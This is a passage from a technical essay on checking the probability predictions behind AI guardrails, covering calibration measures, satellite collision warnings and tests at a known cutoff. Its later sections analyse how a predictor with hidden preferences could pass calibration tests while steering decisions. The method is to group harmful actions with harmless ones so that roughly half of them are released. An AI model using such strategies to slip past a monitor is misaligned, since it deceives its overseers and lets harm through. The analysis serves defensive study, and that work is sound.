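Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated risk, the calculated figure is unreliable. By the rules of probability,

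chance of harm = P(sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm if flawed).

The calculation gives only the probability of harm if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose that probability is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk of harm if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Flaws can also make a calculated risk too high, but correcting a figure of 1 in a billion downwards can hardly change the total.

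Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider as their test case because some people feared it could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist, in a talk, put the probability of a black-hole disaster below 1 in 10^40. Suppose the chance of a flaw in the reasoning was 1 in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw was also 1 in a billion. The probability of disaster would still be 1 in 10^18, which is 10^22 times the physicist's upper limit.

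A mistake in the collider's safety calculation does not by itself make disaster likely. P(harm if flawed) can be tiny if there are other reasons to expect safety, so independent arguments are especially valuable. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But it is hard to know that the flaws are unrelated, since arguments can share a mistaken assumption just as predictors can share an error.

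The same problem arises with a guardrail. Suppose its predictor gives a probability of harm of 1 in 1,000,000 for each action in a large group. This is correct for nearly all of them, but 1 in 10,000 of the actions has a 20% probability of harm. The average risk in the group is then about 21 in 1,000,000, roughly twice the guardrail's cutoff of 1 in 100,000. If nothing distinguishes the dangerous actions from the rest, the guardrail should refuse the whole group, although it could release them all under the 1% cutoff from the screening example.

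The Scientist AI is meant to average over theories. This accounts for the chance that any one theory is false, but not for the network's errors or for possibilities that none of the theories includes.

### Satellite collision warnings

Satellite operators routinely make decisions of this kind. When tracking data suggest that a satellite will pass close to another object, analysts calculate the probability of a collision, and the operator moves the satellite if that probability is above a cutoff, commonly 1 in 10,000. Moving uses fuel and interrupts the satellite's work, while a collision can destroy it and scatter debris.

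*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (Martin, 2016) describes the standard calculation of collision probability. Analysts reduce the encounter between two objects to two dimensions, estimate the distance between them, and assume that the tracking error follows a normal distribution. They then calculate the probability that the true distance is small enough for a collision. Beyond a certain point, worse tracking data lower the computed probability, an effect called *probability dilution*.

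Suppose two objects collide if they pass within 20 metres, and the tracking data put them 1 kilometre apart. The table shows how the computed probability depends on the tracking error (the standard deviation in each direction). The last column gives the chance that the operator would receive a warning if the objects were in fact heading straight for each other.

| Tracking error | Computed probability at an estimated 1 km | Above 1 in 10,000? | Chance of a warning before a real collision |
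|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.0002 in 10,000 | No | 98% |
| 1 km | 1.2 in 10,000 | Yes | 50% |
| 2 km | 0.44 in 10,000 | No | 0% |
| 5 km | 0.08 in 10,000 | No | 0% |

With an error of 200 metres, the low probability is reassuring because the data almost rule out a collision. As the error grows to 1 kilometre, a collision becomes plausible and the probability rises above the cutoff. With still larger errors, the calculation spreads the probability so widely that hardly any falls within the 20 metres that matter. Once the error exceeds about 1.4 kilometres, no estimate can trigger a warning, even one that puts the two objects in the same place.

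Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) connect this to a general result in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*. If an analyst uses a probability distribution to describe uncertainty about a fixed but unknown quantity, there are always false statements that regularly receive a high probability. "These satellites will not collide" can be one of them, because it covers every possible position except a very small area.

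The computed probability can still be a correct reference probability for poor evidence. If all positions were equally likely before tracking, only about 8 in a million encounters with an estimated distance of 1 kilometre and an error of 5 kilometres would end in a collision. Leaving the satellite where it is would then have the lower expected cost. But an operator who follows the rule will receive no warning of the collisions that do occur.

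A satellite can have a low probability of collision either because good data show a safe distance or because the data show almost nothing. More tracking would probably leave the operator's decision unchanged in the first case but could easily reverse it in the second. The operator needs the tracking error as well as the probability to tell the two cases apart.

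## Testing predictions by the decisions they inform

Developers usually check predicted probabilities by comparing them with how often the events happened. But even a tiny mismatch may make every decision wrong, and a large one may do no harm.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days with a 40% prediction and 80% of the days with a 60% prediction, so every prediction is 20 points off. But someone who takes an umbrella when the predicted chance is at least 50% loses nothing from these errors, because correcting the predictions to 20% and 80% would not change any of their decisions.

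*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes the near-50 forecaster, who predicts a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days and 49.99% on the other half. It never rains on the first group of days and always rains on the second. Moving each prediction by 0.01 percentage points would make every forecast 50%, which is perfectly calibrated because it rains on half of all days. Yet someone who carries an umbrella only when the original forecast is above 50% will carry it on every dry day and get wet on every rainy one.

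### From calibration error to loss

Let m(q) be the frequency of the event among all the cases that receive the prediction q. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the two:

ECE = average of |q − m(q)|.

A low ECE limits how much any decision-maker can lose by trusting the predictions. By the same reasoning as for the earlier bound on regret, someone with two actions who trusts them loses at most (K+L) × ECE compared with someone who acts on m(q), which is the best use of the same predictions. Regret instead uses the reference probability p as the benchmark, which may be much more informative.

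ECE is hard to estimate because developers usually have to sort the predictions into bins first. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out that for a forecaster like the near-50 forecaster, the estimate depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. With nine equal bins, both predictions fall into the middle bin and the error appears to be zero. With ten, a boundary at 50% separates them and the error is about 0.5.

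The *distance to calibration* avoids such jumps. It is the smallest average change that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated:

distance = minimum of the average |q − q′| over all calibrated predictors q′.

The distance is 0.0001 for the near-50 forecaster. It is 0.04 for the 40/60 forecaster, because the changes to the predictions may depend on the actual weather. Raising the prediction to 60% on a tenth of all days, all of them dry, and lowering it to 40% on another tenth, all of them rainy, would make both predictions accurate. A small distance does not protect people who use a sharp cutoff, but they regain some protection if they add noise to the predictions before acting on them.

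To measure harm directly, Hu and Wu fix one decision task and calculate

loss from miscalibration = average loss when acting on q − average loss when acting on m(q).

With two actions, this is the average of (K+L)|m(q)−c| over all cases, with a case counted as zero when q and m(q) are on the same side of the cutoff. It is the regret formula with m(q) in place of p. It applies to only one decision-maker, with one set of costs.

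The *Calibration Decision Loss* (CDL) is the largest such loss over all tasks whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, with any number of actions. No one facing such a task can lose more than the CDL, and it is zero only if the predictor is perfectly calibrated. For the 40/60 forecaster it is 0.2. The worst case is a gambler who earns 1 for a correct bet on the weather, nothing for a wrong one, and slightly more than 0.6 for not betting. At predictions of 40% and 60%, a bet on the likelier outcome appears to be worth 0.6, so the gambler never bets, though these bets would have earned 0.8 on average.

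*U-calibration*, which Kleinberg and others introduced in 2023, uses a weaker benchmark:

U-calibration error = maximum over the same tasks of (average loss when acting on q − average loss of the best single action).

U-calibration protects everyone, but only from doing worse than they would by ignoring the forecast and always taking the same action. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 25% chance of rain on half of days, when it never rains, and 75% on the other half, when it always does. The U-calibration error is zero. But someone who minds carrying an umbrella on a dry day slightly less than a third as much as getting wet should carry one whenever the chance of rain is above a cutoff just below 25%. If they trust the forecast, they carry one every day, even though the forecaster's record shows that it never rains when the forecast is 25%.

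| Measure | 40/60 forecaster | Near-50 forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.2 | 0.5001 |
| Distance to calibration | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Loss from miscalibration at a cutoff of 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Calibration Decision Loss | 0.2 | 1 |
| U-calibration error | 0 | about 0.5 |

### How the measures are related

Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The factor of 2 arises because K and L can both be as high as 1. Gopalan and Hu show that the factor is necessary. If a forecaster always predicts 50% and it rains on 51% of days, the ECE is 0.01. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home when the forecast is 50% is right on 49% of days instead of 51%, a loss of 0.02. Hartline and colleagues give the upper limit as ECE, without the 2, but their own example exceeds it, with a loss of 1 and an ECE of 0.5001. Some differences between papers come only from the payoff scale, since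 allowing payoffs from −1 to 1 doubles the CDL.

The CDL can also be far below the ECE. If predictions are spread evenly and each is one percentage point too high, the ECE is 0.01 but the CDL is about 0.0001, for the same reason that a small uniform distortion causes little loss in the screening example.

Simple decisions usually account for most of the CDL, and Hu and Wu prove that the worst two-action task accounts for at least half of it. For the 40/60 forecaster, the loss in the worst two-action task is 0.17, compared with the gambler's loss of 0.2. The U-calibration error is never larger than the CDL, because a decision-maker who knows m(q) can always ignore it.

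The distance to calibration is never larger than the ECE, since replacing every q with m(q) produces a calibrated predictor. But the ECE can be large even when the distance is small, and so can the CDL, as the near-50 forecaster shows.

Developers can estimate the distance with the *smooth calibration error*. This is the largest possible average of w(q) × (outcome − q), where the weight w lies between −1 and 1 and never changes faster than q does. Papers disagree about how closely the two are related:

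| Source | Smallest possible smooth error | Largest possible smooth error |
|---|---|---|
| Hartline and colleagues | ½ × distance | distance |
| Hu and Wu | distance²/32 | distance |
| *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* | ½ × distance | 2 × distance |

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the upper limit that is safe to use. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster predicts 50% on the dry days and 52% on the rainy ones. Always predicting 50% would be calibrated, so the forecaster's distance from calibration is at most 0.01, but the smooth calibration error is 0.0148.

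Hu and Wu also studied forecasters who make a series of predictions while an adversary chooses the outcomes. Their method reduces expected CDL at a rate of nearly 1/√T over T predictions, which no method can achieve for ECE. In this setting, limiting the loss to decision-makers is therefore easier than making every probability accurate.

### Decision calibration

A developer who knows roughly who will use the predictions doesn't need to protect everyone. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define *decision calibration* for a chosen set of cost functions. The predictor has to satisfy

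average predicted loss = average actual loss

for every cost function in the set, combined with every decision rule that would be optimal for some member of the set with the same available actions. The predicted loss is the loss the rule would cause if the predictions were right. For a guardrail it is qL when releasing and (1−q)K when refusing.

This gives each decision-maker in the set two guarantees. Choosing actions with their own loss function works at least as well as choosing with any other member's, and their average loss matches the loss calculated from the predictions. The second guarantee matters to a hospital that can't follow up all its patients and so may never learn the actual losses from its decisions.

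If the set contains only one guardrail, the first guarantee holds trivially, because there is no other rule to compare with. The second can hold by chance. In the screening example, ten unexpected harms among the released actions add 990 units to the actual loss. If 990 of the refused actions also unexpectedly prove harmful, refusing them causes no loss, which removes 990 units, so the actual loss still matches the predicted loss.

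Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, use a stronger version that rules this out. Predictions have to be right on average among the cases where the decision-maker takes each action. For a guardrail, that means the average prediction among released actions equals the frequency of harm among them, and likewise for refused actions. The guardrail then has no *swap regret*, the loss it could have avoided by replacing one action with another wherever it took that action. (For the set of all cost functions with a given number of actions, the two versions coincide.)

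Even the stronger version can miss bad decisions at a single cutoff. Suppose we correct the predictor that halves every probability in the screening example by adding each group's average error to its predictions. This raises the prediction by 0.025 percentage points for every released action and by 10 percentage points for every refused one. Both groups now have the right averages, and refusing all the released actions would make things worse. But the 20,000 actions with true probabilities between 1% and 1.5% still have predictions below 0.8%, so the guardrail still releases them, at a regret of 5,000 units.

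Requiring the same agreement at every cutoff would expose this error. But with only two outcomes, exact agreement at every cutoff is the same as full calibration. Decision calibration saves much more data when there are many outcomes.

Suppose a model predicts the probabilities of seven skin conditions. Even if each probability must be a multiple of a tenth, the model can make 8,008 different predictions, and checking full calibration would require enough patients for each one. The number of possible predictions grows exponentially with the number of conditions. But a hospital that only decides whether to treat sorts all these predictions into two groups.

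In general, a decision-maker divides the possible predictions into regions, one for each available action. The boundaries are straight because expected losses are linear in the probabilities. A test has to cover every such division. More actions allow more intricate divisions into smaller regions, so the test needs more data to tell a real mismatch from chance. Zhao and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes.

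Zhao and colleagues' algorithm for correcting a predictor repeatedly searches for the division into K regions with the largest total mismatch between predictions and outcomes. It stops if that total is within a tolerance ε. Otherwise, it calculates the average error in each region and adds this correction to every prediction there. With enough data, each round reduces the average squared error by at least about ε², so the algorithm must eventually stop. They give a limit proportional to K/ε² rounds. An exact search would take too long, so in practice they make the boundaries between regions gradual and use gradient descent.

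They tested the algorithm on a classifier of skin lesions with about 90% accuracy. In an example with two actions, treating or not treating, the actual loss was generally much higher than the predicted loss before the correction and almost equal to it afterwards. With three actions and 500 randomly generated cost functions, about five rounds were enough to reduce the gap, but the decisions improved only slightly. On ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 categories, the benefit was smaller and the method was more prone to overfitting. In these experiments, the correction mainly helped decision-makers know what losses to expect.

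### What a sample can reveal

In general, no finite sample is enough to estimate the CDL. Suppose a predictor never gives the same prediction twice in a sample. A perfectly calibrated predictor could have produced that sample, but so could one for which m(q) is always 0 or 1, meaning that each prediction is always followed by the same outcome. In hindsight, a decision-maker could replace every prediction with the outcome that followed it. Bairaktari and colleagues consider a calibrated predictor whose predictions are spread evenly from one third to two thirds. For a decision-maker with a squared-error loss, the apparent loss from miscalibration averages 0.24 at any sample size, although the true loss is zero.

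Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, make testing possible by limiting how the predictions can be reinterpreted. The amount of data needed depends on the *VC dimension* of the resulting decision rules, which is the largest number of predictions that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. If a reinterpretation has to preserve the order of the predictions, each rule only separates high predictions from low ones, so the VC dimension is 1 and testing is easy. Rules that pick out a limited number of separate ranges are also testable.

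Even if reinterpretations must be smooth, no finite sample can test predictions against all of them. A smooth function can stay very close to the cutoff and cross it any number of times without ever changing quickly, so the class of smooth reinterpretations has infinite VC dimension.

For order-preserving rules, Gopalan and colleagues show that the loss is small exactly when the *cutoff calibration error* is small. This error is the largest gap between the number of events predicted and the number observed in any range of predictions, as a share of all cases. They also prove that isotonic calibration finds an order-preserving correction that is best for every cost function, so a developer can use it without knowing the users' cutoffs. Neither result covers errors that alternate between neighbouring predictions and cancel out over any wider range.

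Bairaktari and colleagues keep the full range of reinterpretations but ask users to round the predictions before acting. Rounding puts many cases at each value, so a sample can reveal how often the event follows. Their measure, *soft-binned CDL*, works as follows:

1. Round each prediction at random to one of the two nearest points on a grid, so that its average stays the same.
2. Find the cutoff at which miscalibration of the rounded predictions causes the largest loss, ignoring errors too small to distinguish from the effect of rounding.
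3. Repeat with finer grids, halving the spacing each time, and choose the grid on which the larger of the loss and the spacing is smallest. That larger number is the result.

Someone who rounds the predictions to a suitable grid loses at most four times the measured value in any task with payoffs between 0 and 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sampling error falls in proportion to 1/√T for T cases, and no measure with this kind of guarantee can do better. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, compared with eight times for binned ECE. In experiments where the best reinterpretation changed the order of the predictions, the measure also tracked the actual losses, while the cutoff calibration error did not.

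Guarantees that cover every decision-maker are still too loose for a guardrail against rare harm. In the screening example, a single loss can reach 99 units, so even a soft-binned CDL of 0.001 would allow a loss of about 0.4 units per action, or 400,000 units over the million actions. A guardrail with perfect predictions has an expected loss of about 52,000 units. For operators who know their own cutoff, it is better to test the predictions at that cutoff.

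### A test for one known cutoff

The test needs cases with known outcomes, but refused actions have none because nobody carries them out. The operator can run a sample of these actions in a sandbox or ask experts to judge what would have happened, but errors in those judgements will then look like errors in the predictions.

The first step is to compare predicted and observed harms separately among the released and the refused actions. The predicted number of harms in each group is the sum of the predicted probabilities q, and the observed number should vary around it by chance with a standard deviation of √(sum of q(1−q)). This check finds large errors. If a predictor halves every probability in the screening example, a random sample of 100,000 released actions should contain about 50 harms instead of the predicted 25.

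But the check can miss small errors near the cutoff. Suppose the predictor understates the 40,000 probabilities around the cutoff by 0.1 points. Even if the operator had outcomes for all million actions, it would see an average of 287 harms among the released actions, compared with a predicted total of 263. The harm count has a standard deviation of about 16, so that difference could easily be chance. The 950,000 safe actions add random variation without helping to find the error.

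The second step is to compare predictions and outcomes in bands near the cutoff, such as 0.25% to 0.5%, 0.5% to 1%, and 1% to 2%. The operator should choose test cases by their predictions, because a random sample of 10,000 actions would include only about 400 from around the cutoff. The bands also need to extend well below the cutoff. The predictor that halves every probability gives no predictions between 0.75% and 1%, but it places 20,000 actions between 0.5% and 0.75%, where the average prediction is 0.625% and the true frequency is 1.25%. Detecting the error would take about 1,900 outcomes from this band, or about 48,000 from released actions chosen at random.

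These sample sizes come from a standard formula. Let a be the average prediction in a band and b the higher true frequency that the test should detect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the error, the number of outcomes needed is about

n = [(1.645√(a(1−a)) + 1.282√(b(1−b))) / (b−a)]².

| Average prediction | True frequency | Outcomes needed | Regret per wrongful release |
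|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95% | 1.05% | 84,000 | 0.05 units |
| 0.9% | 1.1% | 21,000 | 0.1 units |
| 0.75% | 1.25% | 3,200 | 0.25 units |

Testing several bands increases the chance of a false alarm. With four bands, limiting each band's chance to 1.25% keeps the total at about 5% but requires about 45% more outcomes per band.

Smaller errors are harder to detect, but they also do less harm. Halving an error quadruples the number of outcomes needed to detect it, but also cuts the total regret to a quarter if cases are spread evenly around the cutoff. The 0.1-point understatement causes a loss of 200 units per million actions. To detect it in predictions between 0.9% and 1%, the operator would need outcomes for every action in that band out of about 21 million proposals. Pooling all the actions around the cutoff would reduce this to about two million proposals, but pooling can hide errors in opposite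 directions. Many operators would lose less by tolerating the error than by testing for it.

A pass is more informative if the operator also calculates how wrong the predictions could still be. Suppose the predictions in a band average 0.75%, and 3,200 outcomes include 24 harms, exactly as predicted. The 95% upper limit on the true frequency is still about 1.05%, so releasing these actions might be slightly worse on average than refusing them all, but probably by no more than about 0.05 units per action.

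### What a pass leaves open

Whether the test can find rare errors depends on which other actions have the same prediction. If the ten hidden actions are the only ones with a prediction of 0.1%, their outcomes would quickly reveal the error. If the predictor gives them 0.01% instead, they are grouped with the 950,000 safe actions and raise the expected number of harms in that group from 95 to 97. No realistic test would detect that difference. The regret is 190 units in both cases.

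Errors can also cancel between subgroups, as in the earlier group of actions, which were all given 0.9% although half deserved 1.1% and half 0.7%. Gopalan and Hu describe a stronger requirement, *multicalibration*, that predictions be calibrated within each of a large collection of subgroups. This helps only with subgroups someone thought to include, and each needs enough outcomes of its own. At 21,000 outcomes per band, ten subgroups would need 210,000. Zhao and colleagues caution that their guarantees, too, are averages over a population and don't apply to individual cases.

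A pass also applies only to the kind of cases tested. If harmful actions later become more common and nothing in the actions reveals the change, the guardrail's predicted probabilities of harm will have a uniform downward shift that the earlier test could not have found. An agent that seeks out the guardrail's errors can change the mix of cases even faster.

Finally, a predictor can pass while withholding information, like the earlier one that reported the average risk for every action. A predictor could also do this selectively, by grouping 500 of the actions with a 20% probability of harm with the 950,000 safe ones and reporting the group's true average, 0.0205%, for all of them. The guardrail would then release the 500 dangerous actions, at a regret of 9,500 units, with no calibration error. Comparing predictions with frequencies cannot expose this, because the two match. The operator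 needs other information about the individual actions, for example from a second predictor or a human reviewer who can tell some of the 500 from the rest. A predictor with preferences of its own could also exploit whatever miscalibration the test tolerates.

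## Estimating what a predictor with its own preferences could gain

A predictor can withhold information by accident, but it could also systematically report whatever leads to the decisions it favours, because of a hidden goal or because someone built it that way. This section estimates how many decisions such a predictor could bring about while keeping its measured error within a limit.

In the screening example, calibration does not limit what the predictor can gain. The average risk is below the cutoff, so a predictor that reports this average for every action is calibrated and gets every action released. If the average risk is above the cutoff, a guardrail that has no information about individual actions blocks them all, and the predictor has to provide some accurate information to get any released.

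### Persuading someone who knows the odds

Economists call this problem *Bayesian persuasion*. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces it with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if she has no evidence and convicts 30% if she has perfect evidence.

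The prosecutor can do better by choosing what to investigate. His best investigation always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. It therefore incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty. The judge convicts everyone it incriminates, even though she knows how he designed the investigation and he reports its result honestly.

The only restriction is that the judge's beliefs must average to the true frequency of guilt. Here she assigns guilt a probability of 50% in six cases out of ten and 0% in the other four, which averages to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of beliefs with the right average, some investigation would produce it. In the prosecutor's best design, every acquitted defendant is certainly innocent, and the evidence against every convicted one is only just sufficient, because stronger evidence would mean fewer convictions.

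Like the prosecutor, a perfectly calibrated predictor can choose which cases to group together, even though its predictions must average to the overall frequency of harm.

### Half the harmful actions

Suppose a guardrail with a cutoff of 1% screens a million actions, of which 20,000 (2%) are harmful. The predictor knows which actions are harmful and wants as many of those released as possible. If it reported what it knows, the guardrail would release the 980,000 harmless actions, refuse the 20,000 harmful ones and incur no loss.

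Instead, the predictor puts all the harmless actions into one group and adds harmful ones until they make up 1% of it. It reports a 1% probability of harm for every action in the group and 100% for the remaining harmful actions.

| Report | Actions | Harmful actions among them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 989,899 | 9,899 | Release |
| 100% | 10,101 | 10,101 | Refuse |

Both predictions match the observed frequencies exactly, yet the guardrail releases 49.5% of the harmful actions. It loses about 980,000 units through these actions, the same amount it would have lost by refusing everything. The guardrail therefore gains nothing from a predictor with access to every outcome in advance.

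At exactly 1%, releasing and refusing have the same expected loss, and papers on persuasion usually assume that the person deciding then does what the persuader wants. This assumption hardly matters here, because if the guardrail refuses at 1%, the predictor can report 0.999% and give up only about ten of the harmful releases.

The result follows from the rule about averages. Let b be the overall frequency of harm and s the share of actions released. If the predictor reports c for the released actions and 100% for the rest, then cs + (1−s) = b, so

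s = (1−b)/(1−c), and harmful releases = c(1−b)/(1−c) as a share of all actions.

The number of harmful releases is almost proportional to the cutoff. At a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, grouping would cause only about ten of the 20,000 harmful actions to be released.

An honest predictor with poor evidence could report the same two numbers, 1% and 100%, with the same frequencies of harm. An operator might therefore be suspicious of a predictor that never reports anything below 1%, but couldn't tell from its reports and those frequencies alone whether it was dishonest.

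### A forecaster with a track record

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal a result. No law binds a predictor in this way, but a calibration test can have much the same effect. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study an expert who makes a forecast every period for a decision-maker, who checks the forecasts against past outcomes. As long as the expert passes this test, the decision-maker takes each forecast at face value. If the expert fails, the expert is penalized.

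They prove that, in the long run, a forecaster can pass the calibration test with any pattern of forecasts made by merging truthful ones in the right proportions, and with no other. In their weather example, the true chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster can group some days of each kind together and report 60% and 40% instead. Reporting 100% and 0% would fail the test, because it doesn't always rain after a rainy day. A forecaster can therefore pass while concealing some of what it knows, but not while claiming to know more than it does.

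If the penalty for failing the test is high enough and the process behind the outcomes is statistically stable, the expert's best average payoff equals what it could get by committing to a policy in advance, as the prosecutor does. The test is meant to keep the expert honest, but it also gives the expert the credibility it needs to persuade.

The expert's motive can be an ordinary commercial one. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that gains reputation from precise forecasts but keeps users on the site longer with vague ones. The true chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. For some values of the two benefits, the platform does best by reporting either 15% or 85%. When the true chance is 5%, it reports 15% eight times out of nine and 85% otherwise, and it does the reverse when the true chance is 95%. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but users learn less than the platform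 knows.

A decision-maker would not necessarily do better by dropping the calibration test and learning from experience instead. Jain and Perchet consider one who ignores the forecaster's record and favours whichever actions have worked best so far. Against a broad class of such learning rules, an informed forecaster can still do at least as well as under the test, and sometimes better.

### Adding a calibration allowance

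Practical tests allow some calibration error. Suppose the operator accepts an expected calibration error of up to 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points averaged over all actions. The predictor can then put more harmful actions into the group and still report 1%. The number of harmful releases rises by about a tenth, from 9,899 to 10,909, and 1.1% of the actions in the group are harmful.

The additional 1,010 releases increase the guardrail's loss by 100,000 units, or 0.1 units per action. The increase per action equals (K+L) times the calibration error, which is the most that miscalibration can add. But grouping had already added 980,000 units of loss with no calibration error.

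In general, an allowance of ε lets the predictor get additional harmful actions released, equal to ε/(1−c) of all actions, until no harmful ones are left. In this example, an allowance of 0.01 lets the predictor report 1% for everything and get all 20,000 actions released. With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, an allowance of 0.001 adds about 1,000 harmful releases to the ten the predictor can get by grouping. For a guardrail against rare catastrophes, the allowance can therefore matter far more than the grouping.

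Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out the best predictor under such an allowance for someone whose payoff depends only on the prediction and the decision it leads to. They show that one can always choose it so that the predictions fall into three intervals:

- The lowest predictions are too low, or exactly right.
- The middle ones are exactly right.
- The highest are too high, or exactly right.

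The best predictor puts its permitted calibration error where each unit brings the largest gain. At the optimum, distorting any miscalibrated prediction slightly further would bring the same gain per unit of error, so moving error from one prediction to another would not help. When there are only two possible decisions, the predictor can achieve the maximum gain with a single miscalibrated prediction. In the guardrail example, that prediction is the report of 1%, which understates the risk. The reports of 100% are exactly right, because overstating a risk would not get anything released.

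Finding the three intervals in a real predictor would not show that it has preferences. Feng and Tang note that other researchers have found similar patterns in ordinary neural networks, which underestimate at one end of the scale and overestimate at the other. They suggest that their theorem explains this if one treats the training loss as the principal's payoff, but acknowledge that their assumptions may not cover every loss used in training.

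The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker knows neither the overall frequency of harm nor how the predictor works, and treats every prediction as exactly right as long as the calibration error is within the allowance. The 1,010 additional releases depend on this assumption, because a guardrail that used the group's true harm rate of 1.1% would refuse the whole group. The first 9,899 releases do not depend on it, because even a guardrail that took the predictor's whole strategy into account would do no better by refusing a group in which exactly 1% of the actions are harmful.

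A stricter test does not always help the decision-maker. Feng and Tang give an example in which the decision-maker does better under a moderate allowance than under perfect calibration, because the allowance changes which predictor is best for the principal. In the guardrail example, however, the guardrail does worse with every increase in the allowance up to 0.01.

Feng and Tang give an algorithm that finds the best strategy exactly in polynomial time when the allowance limits either the average calibration error or the largest one. For other ways of averaging the errors, a second algorithm gets as close to the optimum as desired in polynomial time, even if the principal's payoff varies from case to case. An auditor could use these algorithms to calculate the most that a predictor could gain under a proposed test. Both algorithms need the true probability of every kind of case, so the auditor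 would have to use invented cases or a test set with well-understood risks.

### Persuasion under decision calibration

Decision calibration asks for less than full calibration, so it might leave more room for steering. In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) study a sender who must satisfy the stronger version of decision calibration, in which predictions are right on average for each action. Their examples are benevolent. A government agency forecasts growing conditions so that farmers plant a wider range of crops, and an electricity company forecasts strain on the grid so that customers save energy.

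They note that one can turn any approximately decision-calibrated predictor into an approximately calibrated one that leads to the same actions. So when calibration is exact, requiring only decision calibration gives the sender no more influence over a guardrail with a single known cutoff than requiring full calibration does. Decision calibration also doesn't stop the grouping strategy, in which 1% of the released actions and 100% of the refused ones turn out to be harmful, as predicted.

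The receiver is still partly protected, because its swap regret is at most a fixed multiple of the decision calibration error. This multiple grows with the number of actions and with how strongly the outcome affects the receiver's payoff. In the guardrail example, switching every release to a refusal would not reduce losses, so the guarantee holds. But the guarantee only compares actions, and doesn't measure how much better the guardrail could do if the predictor shared its information.

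Tang and colleagues' main result is that a sender can learn to persuade from past cases, without knowing how common each kind of case is. Their algorithm sets up a game in which one player chooses a predictor that serves the sender, and the other increases the penalty on whichever calibration requirement that predictor violates most. The average of the predictors chosen over many rounds is close to the best available. With a single receiver, the sender does as well as a sender who knows the true distribution and can choose from the same predictors.

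The amount of data needed does not depend on the number of possible cases, although halving the tolerance takes about 16 times as much data under the guarantee. Developers should therefore not assume that a predictor needs a complete model of the world to steer decisions well. Ordinary records of cases and outcomes can be enough if something in training rewards the steering.

### Why log loss limits grouping

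Grouping raises log loss substantially. The predictor could have a log loss of zero because it can predict every outcome with certainty. Reporting 1% for the group instead adds 4.6 nats for each of the 9,899 harmful actions and 0.01 nats for each of the 980,000 harmless ones, an average of about 0.055 nats over all million actions. Always reporting the overall frequency of 2% would give an average of 0.098 nats, so grouping loses more than half of the possible reduction in log loss from that baseline.

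To see why calibration misses this, consider a group that receives the prediction q and in which a fraction m of the actions prove harmful. Its added log loss, compared with reporting each action's reference probability p, is

average of D(p‖m) + D(m‖q),

where D(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1−a) log((1−a)/(1−b)) is the expected penalty for reporting b when the true probability is a. The first term measures the information lost by grouping, and the second measures miscalibration. A calibration test looks only at the second term. When the predictor also uses the allowance of 0.001, the total rises to 0.060 nats, of which miscalibration accounts for just 0.00005.

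A limit on log loss is therefore a much tighter constraint here. Suppose the predictor's average log loss has to stay within 0.001 nats per action of the best possible score. Reporting 1% for a certainly harmful action adds 4.6 nats to the total loss, so the predictor can do this for at most about 217 actions in a million. If it also has to be calibrated, it must report 1% for 99 harmless actions for each harmful one, which raises the added loss to 5.6 nats and reduces the maximum to about 179 harmful actions.

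The constraint is weaker when the evidence leaves more doubt. The table shows how much a predictor loses by reporting 1% to get a single action released, for three reference probabilities.

| Reference probability | Added log loss (nats) | Regret (units) | Regret per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 | 1 | 256 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 19 | 44 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 99 | 21 |

If there were enough cases of moderate risk, a predictor that wanted to cause as much regret as possible within a limit on log loss would understate the risk in those cases and not distort its predictions in the obvious ones.

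Log loss also constrains a predictor only if someone knows what score was possible. An operator who sees an average loss of 0.055 nats cannot tell whether the predictor is withholding information or has weak evidence. The operator could tell if a second predictor scored much better on the same actions. During training, nobody needs to know the best possible score, because the optimiser keeps pushing the loss down while grouping keeps it above the minimum. A predictor can therefore steer decisions only if training left its loss above the minimum.

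### The coordinated-underestimate argument

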